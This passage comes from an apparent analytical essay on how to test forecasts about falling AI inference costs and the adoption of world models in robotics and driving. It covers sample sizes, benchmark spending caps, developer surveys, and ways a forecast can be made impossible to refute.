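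These numbers assume that the old rate was exactly 13-fold a year. Roodman estimated it from about three years of data, and with K at 0.3, one standard error either side of such an estimate spans about 9-fold to 18-fold. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the data needed to detect a slowdown to fivefold from 10 quarters to more than 50, but for a slowdown to threefold only from five quarters to seven. It is therefore much easier to show that costs are falling less than 13-fold a year than to show that their fall has slowed.

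In this model, how much we learn about the trend depends on how much time has passed, so 30 monthly figures provide no more evidence than ten quarterly ones. Adding benchmarks helps somewhat. If five benchmarks moved independently, averaging them would cut the requirement from ten quarters to two. But one new AI model can lower the cost on all five at once, and if the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the requirement falls only to six quarters.

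Testers should also decide in advance when they will judge a forecast. Someone who repeats the calculation every quarter and stops at the first alarming result will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

### Provider cost and long tasks

Testers could track provider cost by running one open-weight model on a rented chip and dividing the hourly rent by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour. They would need to hold the response time and the share of cached input constant.

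Because the model stays the same, this test leaves out savings from smaller and better models. If the cost of reaching a fixed score keeps falling quickly but the cost of serving a fixed model doesn't, better models or thinner profit margins must explain most of the fall.

Tracking the cost of long agent tasks requires a benchmark with a generous budget. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models must rebuild 25 real programs without the source code or human help. The hardest would probably take an engineer weeks or months. Many other software benchmarks cap spending at about $1 to $10 a task. With a $10 cap, a job whose cost falls from $1,000 to $50 counts as a failure at both prices, so the results don't show the 20-fold saving.

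The quantity to record is the cost per finished program:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that costs $500 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs an average of $2,000 per successful program, while one that costs $800 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1,000. Many of the original programs are presumably open source, so their code may be in a model's training data. It would be sensible to add new, unpublished programs at each check.

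It may be too early to measure how fast inference costs fall for ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so there is no starting cost yet for work at that standard.

### Testing world models sector by sector

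A survey of developers would need to start from a complete list of companies in a sector and define "world model" for them. It should ask each company whether it used a world model in production during the past month, and whether losing it would delay the next release. Only companies that answer yes to both would count as dependent.

Nearly every company surveyed has to answer. Suppose a sector has 40 companies, 24 reply, and 15 of those depend on a world model. That is 63% of replies, but the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 78%, depending on how many of the other 16 also depend on one. Companies that use world models may also be more willing to reply.

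The later date for warehouse robots is based on the chatbot comparison, which puts majority use around 2031. The date for driving is earlier because its developers already test software in simulation. A check in December 2029 would give some warning. A sector that starts at 2% in December 2026 and doubles every year would reach 16% by then, so a share of only 3% would make a majority by December 2031 very unlikely.

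Checking whether a world model predicts real results takes more robot time than most laboratories use. Testers would take perhaps 20 versions of a robot's control software and publish the model's predicted success rate for each before trying them on the real robot. The versions would need to range from good to bad, because if all were about equally good, a model could do well by predicting 80% every time. With 25 real trials per version and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of more than six points between the predicted and measured rates, so even a perfect world model would probably fail a test that allowed only five. With 200 trials per version, the average gap from chance falls to about two points.

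Cars are harder to test because crashes are rare. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, cars would have to drive about 150 million miles to record 100 of them. Predictions about common events such as hard braking could be tested much sooner, although a model could predict those correctly and still be wrong about crashes.

World models could become standard while hand-written simulators stayed just as common, since many teams use both. A fall in simulator use would therefore support only the stronger claim that world models will replace simulators. Simulated hours would be a poor measure of their relative use. At the illustrative prices used earlier, $3,000 buys 1,000 robot-hours in a world model or a million in a simulator, so a team that split its budget evenly between them would run 99.9% of its simulated hours in the simulator. Counting the companies that released a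 robot without using a hand-written simulator would avoid this problem.

The most informative experiment would probably give two teams the same robot, tasks and budget, and have only one of them use a world model. Somebody independent should choose the tasks before either team starts, since NVIDIA's choice of tasks made GR00T 2 look better. If the team without a world model did about as well, robot makers would have little reason to depend on one. About 200 trials per team would usually be enough to detect a rise in success rate from 80% to 90%, but detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes around 900. The threshold is ten points partly because smaller gains take so many trials to detect, though a five-point gain could be worth a lot of money in a busy warehouse.

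### News that would not settle either forecast

One company's price rise has little effect on the cost of a fixed level of performance unless that company was the cheapest. Even then, the next-cheapest offer limits the increase. If the cheapest model's price doubles from 1 cent to 2 cents a question and a rival charges 1.2 cents for the same score, the cost rises by only 20%.

A fall in AI shares wouldn't refute the forecast either. Phillips connects the 2026 sell-off partly to falling token prices, so investors may have lost money partly because the forecast was right. Kharazian told him that the most advanced business users were also slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model could do much of their work. Cheaper AI can therefore produce sales figures that frighten shareholders. A long financial crisis could eventually slow progress by cutting research and chip purchases,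 but that would show up in the cost tests.

Total spending is an equally poor measure of unit costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reports that Silicon Data's token price index nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then lost almost 20% by early July. Silicon Data describes the index as a proxy for what users are willing to pay at the margin, so neither the rise nor the later fall shows whether the cost forecast is right.

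Most of the misleading news about world-model adoption will look positive, such as funding rounds and relabelled products. The term "world model" is now used well beyond robots and video. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* uses it for a set of shared assumptions that keeps the company's forecasts consistent with one another. That use is reasonable, but a survey that doesn't define the term could count a robot maker that bought such forecasts as a user of world models.

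### How a forecast becomes impossible to refute

A forecast of falling prices is hard to prove wrong if the forecaster can choose the measure afterwards. Zhu assembled 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found a slow fall, a fast fall or no fall, depending on the measure. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions models may have trained on, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the quality-adjusted rate of decline moved by 0.49 log points a year. Starting from a rate of 0.73, such a shift would change the time to a tenfold fall from about three years to either less than two or almost ten, depending on its direction.

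A forecast that can be judged by any of several measures is likely to succeed even if each measure alone probably wouldn't confirm it. If five independent measures each have a 30% chance of showing a tenfold fall, the chance that at least one does is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Real cost measures are related, which reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Sceptics can also choose measures that favour their view, such as flagship prices, chip rents or the Chinese average.

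The dates are just as easy to choose, and they can change the measured rate of decline. The newsletter Latent Space noted that GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship from about four months earlier, at roughly a thirteenth of the price per token. Compounded over a year, that would be a fall of about 2,000-fold, a figure the newsletter advised readers to discount. If the price of that score instead stayed flat for the next eight months, the fall over the year would be only about 13-fold.

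The forecast of world-model adoption is already true for cars if "world model" is defined loosely enough to include occupancy networks. If the definition can become stricter every time a product qualifies, the forecast will never come true. Someone who predicts adoption "within five years" in 2026 and repeats the prediction every year can also never be proved wrong, because the deadline keeps moving.

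### Public forecasting questions

A few public questions already have a quantity and a date, but the quantity is the wrong one for testing these forecasts. Solflare, a cryptocurrency app, offered bets in 2026 on how low the list prices of particular models would go by the end of the year. Traders gave Claude Opus 4.8 a 15% chance of dropping to $4 or less per million input tokens, and Gemini 3.5 Flash a 35% chance of dropping to $1.25. Trading came to about $3,400 on the first question and $500 on the second, so one person with a modest sum could have moved the odds.

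The larger problem is that companies often leave an old model's price alone and release a cheaper model. Someone who bet that GPT-5.4's list price would fall could have lost in the same months that Luna made GPT-5.4's level of performance 12.5 times cheaper.

Questions about fixed-performance cost, or about the share of a sector that depends on world models, are much harder to find. They would need careful wording, since even professionally written forecasting questions often end in disputes or are cancelled. A usable cost question would specify the benchmark, the score, the starting cost, the organisation that runs the test, and what happens if that organisation stops running it. A question about world models would need a survey to measure that share, and someone would first have to agree to fund it.
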